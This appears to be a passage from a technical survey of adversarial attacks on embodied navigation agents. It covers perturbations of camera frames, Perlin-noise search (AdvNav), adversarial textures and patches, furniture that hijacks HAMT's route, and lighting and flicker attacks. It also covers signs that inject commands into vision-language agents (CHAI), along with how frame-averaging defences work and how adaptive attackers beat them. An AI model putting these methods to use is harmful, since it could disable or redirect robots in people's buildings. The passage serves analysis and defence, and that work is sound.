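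Reward UAP adds up the rewards the robot collected from step $t$ to the end of the episode. (A variant uses the victim's own value estimates, which refer to an undisturbed robot.) In Habitat, the reward at each step is the reduction in the robot's distance from the goal along the shortest walkable path, minus a small time penalty, with a bonus on arrival. To compute this reward, the attacker must know the robot's position at every step and have a map of the building. Both are easy to get in a simulator but much harder to get in a real building that belongs to someone else.

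The only feedback Trajectory UAP uses is whether the robot reached its goal. If it did, the action at step $t$ of an episode of length $T$ gets the weight $\gamma^{T-t}$; otherwise, every action gets zero. With $\gamma=0.99$, the last action has a weight of 1 and an action 50 steps earlier has a weight of about 0.61. Each update to the perturbation makes the actions that led to success less probable. A person watching the robot could see whether it reached its goal, but the attacker still needs the frames and the network's parameters to compute the gradient. Failed episodes contribute nothing to the gradient, so fewer episodes are useful for training as the perturbation improves.

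### Results on PointGoal

The attacks targeted agents released by the Habitat team, all trained with PPO on PointGoal, some with a colour camera and some with a depth sensor. Each attack computed its pattern from only five sampled episodes. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal, out of 100 episodes in the Habitat-test set, 994 in Gibson and 495 in Matterport3D. "Standard" applies the method for attacking classifiers to recorded frames.

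| Sensor | Attack | Habitat-test | Gibson | Matterport3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | None | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Colour | Standard | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Colour | Reward UAP | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Colour | Trajectory UAP | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Depth | None | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Depth | Standard | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Depth | Reward UAP | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Depth | Trajectory UAP | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

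The results for depth agents on Gibson give the clearest support for the new objective. The standard pattern cuts their success rate from 0.92 to 0.44, while Reward UAP cuts it to 0.09 and Trajectory UAP to 0.05. In Matterport3D, and for colour agents on Gibson, the standard pattern already cuts the success rate to 0.05 or less, so a better method can barely lower it further.

On Habitat-test with depth, the new attacks gain nothing (0.49 against 0.48). Ying and colleagues repeated this case with more sampled episodes. Reward UAP lowered the success rate to 0.43 with ten episodes and to 0.16 with fifteen. The standard pattern stayed at about 0.5 throughout, and Trajectory UAP ended at 0.47. The gain for Reward UAP is too large to be chance in the 100 test episodes. It suggests that an estimate from five episodes depends heavily on which five are sampled, and that the Gibson figures might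 have been different with another five. The paper does not report how much the results vary when a pattern is recomputed.

The attacked agent's 5% success rate on Gibson is so far below the blind agent's 62% that the perturbed frames must be steering the robot, even though the two experiments used different trained agents. One of the plotted episodes, in which the robot's total reward was −14.38, also supports this. If the time penalty was 0.01 per step, as Savva and colleagues set it, 500 steps account for at most 5 of that, so the robot must have finished more than 9 m farther from its goal than it started.

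### How large the pattern was, and what to compare it with

Ying and colleagues do not state the pixel scale behind their colour budget of 0.5, but they describe it as the traditional setting from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. That earlier paper used an $\ell_2$ budget of 2,000 for images with an average norm of about 50,000, which only makes sense for pixel values from 0 to 255. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the usual size for such networks, 2,000 is about 5.2 brightness levels per value. The budget of 0.5 was about a tenth of that if the colour frames in Habitat also ran from 0 to 255, and about 25 times as large if they ran from 0 to 1.

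A depth budget of 0.03 would be negligible on a scale from 0 to 255, but on a scale from 0 to 1 it is 3% of the sensor's range, or 30 cm if the range is 10 m. Depth therefore probably ran from 0 to 1 and colour from 0 to 255.

On that reading, the colour attack works with a remarkably small change to each frame. Rounding to whole brightness levels would largely erase that change, as it would the smallest perturbations of Huang and colleagues, unless the attacker concentrated the change in fewer pixels. On the other reading, the change is so large that it would be no surprise that the robot got lost.

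Ying and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size, which would have distinguished these cases. Tekgul and Marchal did test random noise, but on Atari games, so their result can't replace that test. Ying and colleagues also did not test any defence, whether a temporal check or something simpler. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained an image classifier on images that carried universal patterns. A new pattern computed against the retrained network still changed 76.2% of labels, compared with 93.7% before retraining.

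*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024) objects to the idea of producing such a pattern with a sticker on the sensor, because attackers typically have no control over the robot's camera. Optics also limit what a film on the lens could do. It filters the light passing through it, so its effect depends on the scene, and it sits so close to the lens that it is far out of focus. It could tint or darken broad areas of the image, but it could hardly add a fine pattern with a chosen value at each pixel. Compromised software is a much more plausible way to add the patterns used in these experiments.

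### AdvNav: a search that needs no gradients

*AdvNav* (Li and Jiang, 2026) builds its perturbation from Perlin noise without using gradients. Perlin noise is a computer-graphics texture in which brightness and colour vary gradually, like haze or dust on a lens. A few parameters describe each texture, so the attack searches over far fewer values than there are pixels. It applies the same pattern to every frame of an episode but prepares a separate one for each instruction, so the pattern is universal only within an episode.

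The search runs in rounds:

1. It takes the best pattern so far and makes ten candidates by adding a different texture to each.
2. It runs the agent through the complete instruction once with each candidate.
3. It scores the candidates by how much more they disturb the agent than the current pattern does. Candidates that push the agent off the reference route rank above those that do not.
4. If the best candidate is an improvement, it becomes the current pattern. If none is, the search keeps the old pattern and subtracts textures in the next round instead of adding them (or the reverse).
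5. It combines and randomly alters the two best textures to produce the next ten, as in a genetic algorithm.

For candidates that change the route, the score combines the increase in navigation error with the loss of SPL. That score says nothing about a candidate that leaves the route unchanged, so for those the search uses

$$\mathcal{R}=\sum_{t}\big(z_t^{\text{wrong}}-z_t^{\text{right}}\big),$$

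where $z_t^{\text{right}}$ is the probability of the correct action at step $t$ and $z_t^{\text{wrong}}$ that of the most probable incorrect one. If a candidate moves these from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.4, the agent still does the right thing, but the step's contribution rises from −0.3 to −0.1 and the search learns that it is getting closer.

Li and Jiang tested two agents on Room-to-Room routes in eleven unfamiliar buildings, in the version where the agent jumps between panoramas. HAMT, a transformer trained for the task, combines the instruction, the current view, and earlier views and actions. MapGPT uses a general vision-language model, with no training for navigation, to choose each move. HAMT was tested on 2,349 instructions and MapGPT on 165, once with Qwen3-VL-32B and once with GPT-4V, which dates from 2023. For comparison, Li and Jiang tuned three cruder disturbances with the same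 number of queries. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Disturbance | HAMT | MapGPT, Qwen3-VL | MapGPT, GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 7.67 | 48.60 | 55.26 |
| Black mask over part of the view | 38.74 | 17.78 | 27.40 |
| Gaussian noise | 19.10 | 58.76 | 76.92 |
| AdvNav | 49.70 | 65.96 | 87.30 |

These rates cover only the episodes that succeeded without an attack. HAMT's figures are consistent with 1,487 such episodes, 739 of which failed under AdvNav. Those failures are about 31% of all 2,349 episodes. SPL fell from 57.69% to 29.35% for HAMT, from 61.12% to 18.00% for MapGPT with Qwen3-VL, and from 39.91% to 4.71% for MapGPT with GPT-4V.

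On HAMT, AdvNav beats the black mask by 11 points in a large sample, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. On MapGPT, it beats Gaussian noise by 7 points with Qwen3-VL and 10 with GPT-4V, but each test used fewer than 110 episodes, and either difference could be due to chance. The sizes of the disturbances are also hard to compare, because a black mask and a faint haze are not equal amounts of interference, and Li and Jiang define a budget $\epsilon$ but give no value for it. They support their claim that the noise is inconspicuous with example images and a perceptual similarity score.

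### Where AdvNav's success comes from

Li and Jiang removed parts of the method in turn and tested each version on HAMT with 165 sampled instructions. The full method succeeded in 47.87% of the episodes that HAMT completes when not attacked. Random search over the same kind of smooth noise, without feedback from the agent's behaviour, succeeded in 23.40%, about half the full method's rate.

Most of the rest comes from the action probabilities. The rate was 45.74% with only those as feedback and 30.85% with only the route-level score. The percentages are consistent with a total of 94 episodes, so the full method's 47.87% is only two episodes better than 45.74%. An attacker who can't read the probabilities would probably get a rate closer to 31%.

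Another comparison kept the smooth noise but replaced AdvNav's search procedure with natural evolution strategies, a standard gradient-free method. This reached 39.33%, against a listed 47.87% for AdvNav. The two percentages don't appear to come from the same sample, because 47.87% fits 45 of 94 episodes, while 39.33% fits 35 of 89 and no whole number out of 94. On a sample whose results do fit 89 episodes, AdvNav reached 47.19%, or 42 episodes, which would make its advantage seven episodes.

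The attack success rate also depends on the number of runs allowed. With ten candidates per round, the rate was 38.20% after ten rounds and 47.19% after twenty, and five more rounds did not raise it. A rate of 49.70% on HAMT therefore means that, for about half of the instructions HAMT normally completes, up to 200 runs were enough to find a pattern that made it fail. The average search took 6.77 rounds, or about 68 complete runs of the same instruction from the same starting point, and lasted less than four minutes in the simulator. A physical robot would take far longer to complete these runs, and its owner would probably notice them.

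Li and Jiang call this a black-box attack because it uses no gradients, but the search needs the probability of every available action at each step. It also needs the correct action, the location of the goal and the length of the shortest path. The paper does not explain how it gets action probabilities from MapGPT, whose language model gives its decision as text. The realistic attacker is someone who has a copy of the agent and a scan of the building, and can test the attack privately beforehand.

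### Failures that might have happened anyway

A language-model agent may give different answers to the same input, so MapGPT might complete an instruction once and fail on a second run with clean images. A search that replays the instruction dozens of times has many chances to encounter such a failure. If the agent failed 2% of its runs regardless of the image, the probability of at least one failure in 68 runs would be $1-0.98^{68}$, or about 75%. Running the clean agent as many times as the attacked one and counting the failures would control for this, but Li and Jiang do not report doing so.

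Their own figures suggest that the problem is real. HAMT's four attack success rates all fit the same 1,487 undisturbed successes, as they should for an agent that behaves identically every time. MapGPT's do not share a total. With Qwen3-VL, the brightness shift's 48.60% fits 52 of 107 episodes, the Gaussian noise's 58.76% fits 57 of 97, and AdvNav's 65.96% most plausibly fits 62 of 94. If all three used the same 165 instructions, then at least 13 instructions that succeeded in one clean run failed in another. (Different samples of instructions would also produce different totals.)

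The black mask provides a rough upper limit on this effect. It had the same number of queries, and so about as many chances to benefit from random failures, but it succeeded in only 17.78% of episodes with Qwen3-VL and 27.40% with GPT-4V. Unless the searches counted failures differently, chance can't explain most of AdvNav's success rates of 65.96% and 87.30% on the same models. Chance could still account for a substantial part of them, and it makes the narrow lead over Gaussian noise even harder to interpret.

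Li and Jiang also do not test whether a pattern tuned for one instruction works for another, or from a starting point half a metre away. Ying and colleagues' patterns had to work across hundreds of episodes from a handful of samples, which is much harder. Their results are more relevant to an attacker who gets one chance to tamper with a camera and can't predict the robot's next instruction, despite the uncertainty about the budget.

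## Altered objects, patches and lighting in the scene

An attacker without access to the camera feed can still change what the camera sees by repainting a chair, sticking a patch on a television or dimming the lights before the robot arrives. The change has to work from wherever the robot stands, and it appears in only some of the frames. However, as the robot moves, an altered object shifts in the image with the rest of the scene, so comparing successive frames does not expose it.

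### Making one texture work from many viewpoints

In Habitat's camera, a flat object of width $w$ seen head-on from distance $d$ appears about $128\,w/d$ pixels wide. A poster 0.5 m across is 64 pixels wide from 1 m away and 16 pixels wide from 4 m, and it appears half as wide from 60 degrees to the side. If the poster has a 512 by 512 texture, each camera pixel at 4 m averages a 32 by 32 block of texture points, so a fine black-and-white pattern that works at close range turns plain grey.

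The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which optimises the average result over many sampled viewpoints. If $S_T$ is the scene with texture $T$ on the object, and $V$ is a distribution of camera positions $x$, the attacker looks for

$$T^*=\arg\min_T\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim V}\big[L(o)\big], \qquad o=R(S_T,x),$$

where the loss $L$ is small when the agent does what the attacker wants. The gradient for one view follows from the chain rule:

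$$\nabla_T L=\Big(\frac{\partial o}{\partial T}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_o L .$$

The factor $\nabla_o L$ is the pixel gradient that FGSM also uses. The other factor is how much each point of the texture contributes to each pixel. Computing it requires a differentiable renderer, graphics software that calculates derivatives as well as images. A point that supplies a quarter of a pixel's colour receives a quarter of that pixel's gradient, and a point hidden from the camera receives none. The attacker averages the resulting texture gradients over the sampled views, adjusts the texture and repeats. If brightening a point helps the attack in views from the left and harms it equally in views from the right, the two contributions cancel and the point does not change.

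In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) developed two refinements for a simulated robot gripper with a camera on its wrist. Near and far views require conflicting changes to a texture, so their method starts with far views to set the coarse pattern and gradually moves to near ones to fill in detail. Because the robot's behaviour determines which views occur, they also collect views by running the policy for ten steps at a time with the current texture in place, and choose a loss that draws the gripper towards the altered object to keep it in view. The same difficulty arises with a navigation agent, because once it turns away from an altered sofa, the sofa can affect it only through its memory.

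Photorealistic simulators built on engines such as Unreal are not differentiable, so attackers often optimise in simpler, differentiable renderers. The resulting attacks lose strength under realistic lighting and materials, which prompted the development of *UNDREAM* (2025), a software framework that connects the simulators to these renderers.

### Choosing objects from the agent's trajectory

*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first attack of this kind on embodied agents. The task was embodied question answering, in which an agent is asked a question about an object in a simulated house, such as which room the chessboard is in, and walks towards the object before answering. The attack mainly targeted PACMAN, a 2018 agent, with white-box access to it.

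The attack uses the agent's recent frames to choose which objects to alter, because a house contains far more than an attacker would want to repaint. For each frame, it computes how strongly the probability of the correct answer depends on the network's internal features for that frame, and reduces this to a single weight. It then alters the textures of all the objects in the three frames with the highest weights, giving more influence to frames with higher weights. For each object, it optimises over five views from a metre away, spread over a half circle. No pixel of a rendered frame may change by more than 32 of 255 brightness levels.

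PACMAN answered 50% of questions correctly when it started 10 steps from the target and 40% when it started 50 steps away. The attack cut these figures to 6% and 3%. Two earlier methods, designed for static 3D scenes, left accuracy between 13% and 17%, so choosing the objects by their place in the trajectory strengthened the attack.

A separate version of the attack tried to make the agent stop early. Starting 50 steps away, PACMAN normally moved 1.86 m closer to its target and ended 3.82 m from it, but under attack it moved only 0.10 m closer and ended 5.58 m away. From 10 steps away, the attack made no real difference (1.06 m against 1.05 m), because the agent hardly moved even without it. The same altered scenes also stopped a version of the agent without memory, which ended 5.70 m from the target instead of 4.17 m. Memory gave PACMAN no visible protection, though that memory was not designed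 as a defence.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Even without an attack, PACMAN covered only a third of the distance to a target 50 steps away. Liu and colleagues also found that their textures were less effective when they saved the altered scenes and loaded them into the dataset's ordinary renderer. They suspect that JPEG compression and slight differences between the two renderers were responsible. Printing a texture and wrapping it around a real sofa would distort it more than either of these. Retraining PACMAN on attacked scenes raised its accuracy under attack from 6% to 24%.

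### A semi-transparent patch on the goal

Repainting a whole object is expensive, and most people would notice. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues instead attach a patch to the object the robot is looking for. They tested the attack on a modular ObjectNav agent from 2023 that uses Mask R-CNN to detect objects in each frame. The attack needs white-box access only to this detector. If the detector never finds a television, the other modules have no location to steer the agent towards.

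The method places virtual cameras on circles of several sizes around the object and keeps only the positions from which the detector recognises it, since the attack can gain nothing where the detector already fails. It optimises the colours of the patch at a constant opacity first and then the opacity of each point, because optimising both together from the start tends to produce conspicuous patches. With fixed opacity, a stronger attack requires a more visible patch. At 20% opacity the detector missed a television in 22% of views, only slightly more than the 19% it missed without a patch, while at 60% opacity it missed the television in 91% of views.

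Optimising the patch from 20 views instead of one raised the share of views in which the detector missed the television from 74.38% to 89.26%. Optimising its opacity as well raised this to 98.35%. The stated test set is 100 views not used in the optimisation, but 100 views can't yield these percentages. All three match whole numbers of views out of 121, which suggests that the count includes the 20 training views.

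The navigation tests used scenes from HM3D in Habitat. The table gives success rates in percent. "Camouflage" refers to an adaptation of Liu and colleagues' texture attack.

| Goal | No attack | Camouflage | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 100.00 | 100.00 | 60.00 |
| Plant | 93.75 | 37.50 | 62.50 |
| Bed | 94.11 | 94.11 | 94.11 |
| Chair | 100.00 | 100.00 | 83.33 |
| Sofa | 100.00 | 100.00 | 78.57 |
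| Toilet | 81.25 | 75.00 | 56.25 |
| Average | 94.85 | 84.44 | 72.46 |

Chen and colleagues describe 100 episodes for each category, but judging by the percentages, they probably ran far fewer. The success rates for the plant match 15, 6 and 10 successes in 16 episodes, and those for the toilet match 13, 12 and 9. With samples that small and only one randomly chosen scene per category, the average drop of 22 points is believable but the ranking of the objects is not. The patch did not change the success rate for beds, perhaps because it covers so little of the bed.

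The agent still reached 60% of the televisions, even though the detector missed them from 98% of viewpoints. One possible reason is that a walking robot sees an object many times and may need to recognise it only once or twice. If so, defences that deliberately seek out new viewpoints may also help. Another possible reason is that Habitat's renderer can't show transparent materials, so the patch in the navigation tests looked different from the one the attack had optimised. It was also more visible, so the experiments tested the effect on navigation with one version of the patch and subtlety with another.

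### An object that redirects the agent

In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) altered one piece of furniture so that the navigation agent HAMT, on reaching it, would abandon its instruction and either stop or follow a route the attacker chose. The attacker has HAMT's weights and a 3D model of the building but does not know the instruction or how the agent reached the furniture.

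If $\hat v_1,\dots,\hat v_n$ are the moves on the attacker's route, ending with "stop", the loss for one training episode is

$$\ell=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln \pi\big(\hat v_t \mid I,\ \text{route so far},\ \text{views so far}\big),$$

where $I$ is the instruction. The loss falls as the whole sequence becomes more probable, and it includes moves made after the object has gone out of sight, which the object can influence only through the agent's history. The optimisation averages over at least five episodes that pass the object with different instructions. Each colour value of the texture may change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 brightness levels. One attack took an average of 40 minutes to compute.

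Yang and colleagues moved HAMT along the correct route to the object, then let it choose its own actions. On Room-to-Room instructions not used to train the attack, it stopped immediately in 75.98% of episodes, compared with 0.98% when the object was unaltered. On Room-Across-Room, which has longer routes, the figures were 25.20% and 14.17%. HAMT had learned to expect routes averaging about ten steps there, which gave it some unintended resistance to an attack meant to stop it after four to six.

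Redirecting the agent was harder. HAMT ended within 3 m of the attacker's destination in 21.61% of Room-to-Room episodes, against 3.66% without the attack, while its success at the original task fell from 82.42% to 53.85%. The attack therefore made HAMT fail its original task more often than it brought HAMT to the attacker's destination. In Room-Across-Room, 78.74% of attacked routes reached the attacker's destination at some point, against 35.43% without the attack, but only 20.47% of attacked routes ended there.

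The number of viewpoints rendered during optimisation affected the attack's success more than the strength of the colours did. The agent reached the attacker's destination in 4.08% of test episodes with one viewpoint, 12.25% with two and 19.05% with three, which is consistent with 6, 18 and 28 of 147 episodes. Tripling the colour budget from 0.1 to 0.3 added only four successful episodes. The attack worked better with larger objects and with training episodes that approached the object from more varied directions. Whether the instruction mentioned the object made no measurable difference.

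Three viewpoints were enough partly because this version of the task has so few of them. HAMT jumps between panoramas, each made up of 36 images, and the object had to fill at least 40% of one of those images. A robot that moves 0.25 m at a time would see an object such as a sofa from dozens of distances and angles, often at the edge of the frame. HAMT had also trained in the buildings used for the attack. Yang and colleagues do not address whether anyone could carry out the attack in a real building.

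### Ordinary room lighting

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* that robots will rarely meet such strange textures. Their attack instead changes the brightness of the whole scene with a single lamp-like control. They tested two agents in AI2-THOR. SPOC learned by imitating shortest paths, and FLaRe is SPOC after further reinforcement learning. The tasks were ObjectNav, Fetch (find an object and pick it up) and RoomVisit (enter every room).

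The static attack keeps the brightness constant during an episode. In each round it runs the whole episode twice, once slightly brighter and once slightly darker than the current setting, and scores both runs by

$$J=\sum_{t=1}^{\hat T}\frac{t}{\hat T}\,\|p_t-G\|_2,$$

where $p_t$ is the robot's position, $G$ the goal and $\hat T$ the number of steps taken. Late errors count more because the robot has less time to correct them. The brightness usually moves towards the worse run, with an occasional step the other way, and the search ends as soon as a run fails.

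The dynamic attack switches the light on and off during the episode. At every step, the attacker compares the actions the agent would take with the light on and with it off, and flips the switch if that would turn the robot further away from the goal. Li and colleagues call both attacks black-box because neither uses gradients, but the attacker must know the goal and the robot's position. For the dynamic attack, the attacker must also show the agent the same moment under both lighting conditions, which requires a copy of the agent and a simulation of the room.

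The table gives attack success rates as percentages of the episodes in which the agent succeeds in normal light. "Wall textures" is a comparison attack that repeatedly changes the walls and keeps the changes that work.

| Disturbance | SPOC, ObjectNav | SPOC, Fetch | SPOC, RoomVisit | FLaRe, ObjectNav | FLaRe, Fetch | FLaRe, RoomVisit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random brightness | 23.23 | 75.00 | 23.75 | 12.20 | 17.27 | 15.08 |
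| Wall textures | 54.90 | 87.50 | 50.62 | 37.57 | 53.98 | 45.53 |
| Static light | 60.38 | 100.00 | 52.44 | 47.27 | 68.81 | 57.48 |
| Static, then switched | 96.23 | 100.00 | 70.73 | 52.73 | 93.58 | 74.80 |

The static results have the same weakness as AdvNav's, because the search can rerun an episode until it fails by chance. The three SPOC ObjectNav figures for random brightness, wall textures and static light are consistent with 23 failures in 99 episodes, 56 in 102 and 64 in 106. The three episode totals should be the same, so SPOC apparently doesn't solve the same episodes every time, even in normal light. If each run at a random brightness had an independent 23% chance of failing, 65% of episodes would fail at least once in four attempts, which is more than failed under the static attack. This calculation overstates the role of luck, because some episodes are surely easier than others.

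Li and colleagues also report that SPOC's overall success rate varied by less than ten percentage points (fewer than 20 of 200 episodes), with no trend, as they raised the brightness from 0 to 2. A random brightness nevertheless turned 23 successes into failures, so at some settings other episodes must have gone from failure to success. Constant light seems to change which episodes succeed more than how many, so an attacker who can't test it on the particular episode beforehand would gain little from it.

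Switching the light during the episode has a much larger effect, but mostly when it switches often enough to flicker. The attack success rate for SPOC on ObjectNav was 60% with constant light, between 63% and 65% with one, two or three switches, and 96% with no limit on the number of switches. The same number of switches at random moments achieved 86%, so most of the gain came from the flicker itself and about ten points from its timing. For FLaRe on ObjectNav, switching added only five points.

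A flickering light is also the only one of these scene-fixed attacks that does not change the image smoothly. It changes the whole image in a single step while the robot has barely moved, so a comparison of successive frames would detect it immediately. However, the same comparison would also flag people switching lights on and off.

### Newer agents and tests outside the simulator

All four attacks were tested only in simulation. The most recent models they targeted are SPOC (2024) and FLaRe (2025), while HAMT dates from 2021. Wang and colleagues' 2025 survey still described research on attacking navigation agents as relatively limited. Li and Jiang's tests on MapGPT do not fill this gap, because their pattern is fixed to the image rather than placed in the scene.

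The clearest step towards current models and real hardware is *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a scene-fixed attack that puts misleading written instructions, such as signs, where the camera will see them. It targets agents built on large vision-language models, which read the text and may treat it as a command. The tests covered emergency landing by drones, driving, and tracking objects from the air, and a fourth used a real robotic vehicle. A sign needs only legible letters, rather than fine texture, to work from different viewpoints, so it avoids much of the difficulty that expectation over transformation addresses. Lee and colleagues also report that their textured object works in the real world, but on a robot that reaches for things. *Tex3D* (2026) likewise uses adversarial 3D textures against vision-language-action models, the family that includes Uni-NaVid.

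Some studies have tested newer agents under different lighting, without an attacker. *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025) reports that NaVid, which uses only colour images, succeeded in 22% of episodes in unfamiliar buildings under bright panel lighting and in 10% under a much dimmer setting. CMA, an older agent that also has a depth sensor, fell from 19% to 17%. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, low light changed the success rate of VLFM, which builds its map from depth, by a couple of percentage points at most. An attacker who can dim the lights therefore has a better chance against an agent that uses only colour images, whether it is old or new.

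### What a defender would notice

Yang and colleagues allow their textures to shift colours by almost a third of the full range on a large piece of furniture, so a person in the room would probably notice the change. Liu and colleagues limit the change to 32 levels, which is less obtrusive, but they alter several objects. Chen and colleagues' patch could pass for a faint print or a reflection if a real transparent film looked as it does in their renderings, but nobody has checked this with human observers. A constant change in brightness adds nothing odd to the scene, and a visitor would at most think the room dim. A sign is in plain view, and its text would reveal the attack to anyone who read it before the robot did.

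If the robot's software keeps earlier images of the room, a repainted chair or a new patch shows up as a local change in a place where the furniture has not moved, although a new cushion would look much the same. Dimmer light alters nearly every pixel but leaves edges and shapes where they were. Paint, film and light do not change the distance to a surface, so a depth camera would register almost nothing. Depth is therefore useless for detecting these attacks but valuable for avoiding walls during them, although it can't show whether a flat rectangle is a television.

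## Averaging and filtering across frames

The simplest temporal-consistency defence gives the policy the mean or median of the last $k$ frames instead of the current frame. It needs no retraining and very little computing time. It works if the scene changes little between frames while the perturbation changes more, because combining the frames then preserves the scene and weakens the perturbation.

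### What an average removes

If the camera is still, the true frame $o$ is the same at every step, and the mean of the last $k$ frames is

$$\bar o_t = o+\bar\delta_t, \qquad \bar\delta_t=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\delta_{t-i}.$$

Suppose that $k=4$ frames are averaged and that each pixel has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 8 brightness levels in each frame. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the noise over four frames has a standard deviation of $8\sqrt{4}=16$ levels, and the mean has a standard deviation of 4, half the original. Halving it again would take 16 frames. Averaging does not reduce a universal perturbation, because it is the same in every frame.

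Frame-wise perturbations usually fall between these cases. If the changes to a pixel in any two of the frames have correlation $\rho$, the mean has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}.$$

With four frames and a correlation of 0.5, 79% of the perturbation remains, and with a correlation of 0.9, 96% remains.

An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence and optimised against it, can raise the correlation to 1. The attacker works out which perturbation would do most harm to the averaged frame and adds it to all four frames. Every frame stays within the budget and nothing cancels. The attacker does lose speed, however, because

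$$\bar\delta_t-\bar\delta_{t-1}=\frac{\delta_t-\delta_{t-4}}{4},$$

which is at most $\epsilon/2$ for any pixel. With a budget of 8 levels, it takes four steps to swing the averaged perturbation from +8 to −8. Averaging therefore forces a frame-wise attack to behave like a temporally coupled one. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, derive a similar result for robot arms that average their movement commands: independent noise shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt k$, while a slowly growing offset passes through almost unchanged.

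A median removes brief, large disturbances better than a mean does. If a pixel reads 100, 100, 180, 100 and 100 in five frames, the mean is 116 and the median is 100. But a median can do less than a mean against FGSM, which shifts each reading to either $100+\epsilon$ or $100-\epsilon$. The median is then also one of these two values, so the perturbation keeps its full size, whereas a mean of five readings with random signs would typically leave 45% of it.

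### Frames from a moving robot

Habitat's standard actions don't include waiting, so a navigation agent's view changes at almost every step until it stops. Each 10-degree step of a continuous turn shifts the scene by at least 23 pixels. The average of four frames therefore contains four copies of a door frame, each at a quarter of its normal contrast, spread over about 74 pixels. The policy wasn't trained on such images, and the blur may do more harm than the attack.

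Larger turns make this much worse. In *GG-Nav* (2026), a simulated robot searches for objects in HM3D scenes. It turns 30 degrees at a time, and its camera has a 79-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide. One turn moves whatever was at the centre of the image by about 224 pixels, or 35% of the width. After three turns in the same direction, nothing in the oldest of four frames is still in view.

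The defence therefore has to align the frames before combining them. For Habitat's camera, a point on the middle row at $u$ pixels from the centre moves to

$$u'=128\tan\!\Big(\arctan\frac{u}{128}+\theta\Big) \quad\text{or}\quad u'=\frac{u\,d}{d-0.25},$$

where the first formula is for a turn by the angle $\theta$ and the second for a forward step of 0.25 m towards a surface at depth $d$. Turning requires only the angle, but moving forward requires the depth of every pixel. A point 64 pixels from the centre moves outwards by 9 pixels if it is 2 m away and by about 3 if it is 5 m away.

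In Habitat, the idealised GPS and compass supply the robot's exact movement. A real robot has to estimate it, and an error of one degree in the heading misplaces the centre of the image by about 2 pixels, enough to blur fine detail. The robot could estimate its movement from the images using optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel between two frames, but an attacker who controls the frames can also corrupt the flow. *Detection Defenses* (2023) covers such attacks and reports that two published defences against adversarial patches are ineffective against attackers who account for them. Wheel sensors or a gyroscope are safer sources, since an attack on the camera does not affect them.

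Alignment also changes which attacks averaging can weaken. Shifting older frames to match the scene misaligns the copies of a universal pattern. If the pattern is fine-grained, the copies partly cancel, as independent noise would. A smooth haze like AdvNav's is weakened less because neighbouring parts of it are similar. A poster on a wall keeps its full strength because it is part of the scene, so its copies stay aligned.

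Some of the image gets no protection, because the older frames don't show it. After a 10-degree turn, a strip about 38 pixels wide, or 15% of the image, is new. An attacker who knows of the defence can concentrate the perturbation there. The strip is on the side the robot is turning towards, where it may be about to choose a doorway.

### Slower reactions

Even perfect alignment corrects only for the robot's own movement. If a person steps into a corridor, the mean of four frames shows them at 25% of their normal contrast in the first frame and at full contrast only in the fourth. A median of five frames omits them from the first two frames, and in that time a robot moving forward covers half a metre. A longer window suppresses more noise but adds more delay.

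### Filtering features or actions instead

Averaging pixels has the advantage of shrinking a perturbation before the network can amplify it. Averaging the encoder's features starts from errors that the network has already amplified, but it avoids presenting the encoder with blurred images. The features still need aligning. This is possible in the earlier layers of a network, where features keep the layout of the image. Themis, the defence described in *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2022), uses optical flow to carry clean features from selected video frames to the frames between them, and inaccurate flow introduces errors. The short vector at the end of Habitat's encoder has no such layout to shift. (The agent's GRU memory already combines these vectors over time, with weights it learned in training.)

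Averaging the action probabilities needs no images, but it mixes decisions that the policy made for different places. If a robot moving forward reaches its goal and the policy's probability of stopping rises from 0.05 to 0.9, the four-step average rises to 0.26, then 0.48, then 0.69. The robot takes two more forward steps before it stops, which puts it outside Habitat's limit of 0.2 m. The same delay protects it from a false stop. If an attacker raises the probability to 0.9 in a single frame, the average only reaches 0.26 and the robot keeps moving. To stop the robot, the attacker has to hold the probability there for three frames.

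Some robot arms avoid the mixing problem because their policies predict a short sequence of future movements from each observation. Successive sequences overlap, so the robot has several predictions for the same moment and can combine them without alignment. The usual method is to take a weighted mean. Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, used the median instead and tested it on simulated arms whose policies made seven or eight predictions for most moments. A white-box attacker perturbed three consecutive observations out of every seven. When the task was to move a can into a bin, the arm succeeded in 33.5% of 200 episodes with the mean and 67.5% with the median.

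The median helps because it stays within the range of the clean predictions, however large the corruption, as long as fewer than half of the predictions are corrupted. Jiang found that the median never left that range in 53,704 moments that met this condition, while the mean left it in 81% to 93% of them, depending on the test.

An attacker can still move the median within the range. To measure the effect, Jiang directly replaced the corrupted predictions with the values that would move the median furthest. In a task of fitting a nut onto a peg, the success rate was 83.5% when the replacement values were chosen separately at each moment and 65.0% when they pushed in a consistent direction over time. Neither the mean nor the median helped against a patch fixed in the scene, which shifted all the predictions in nearly the same way. The arm moved the can successfully in 19% of episodes with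 either.

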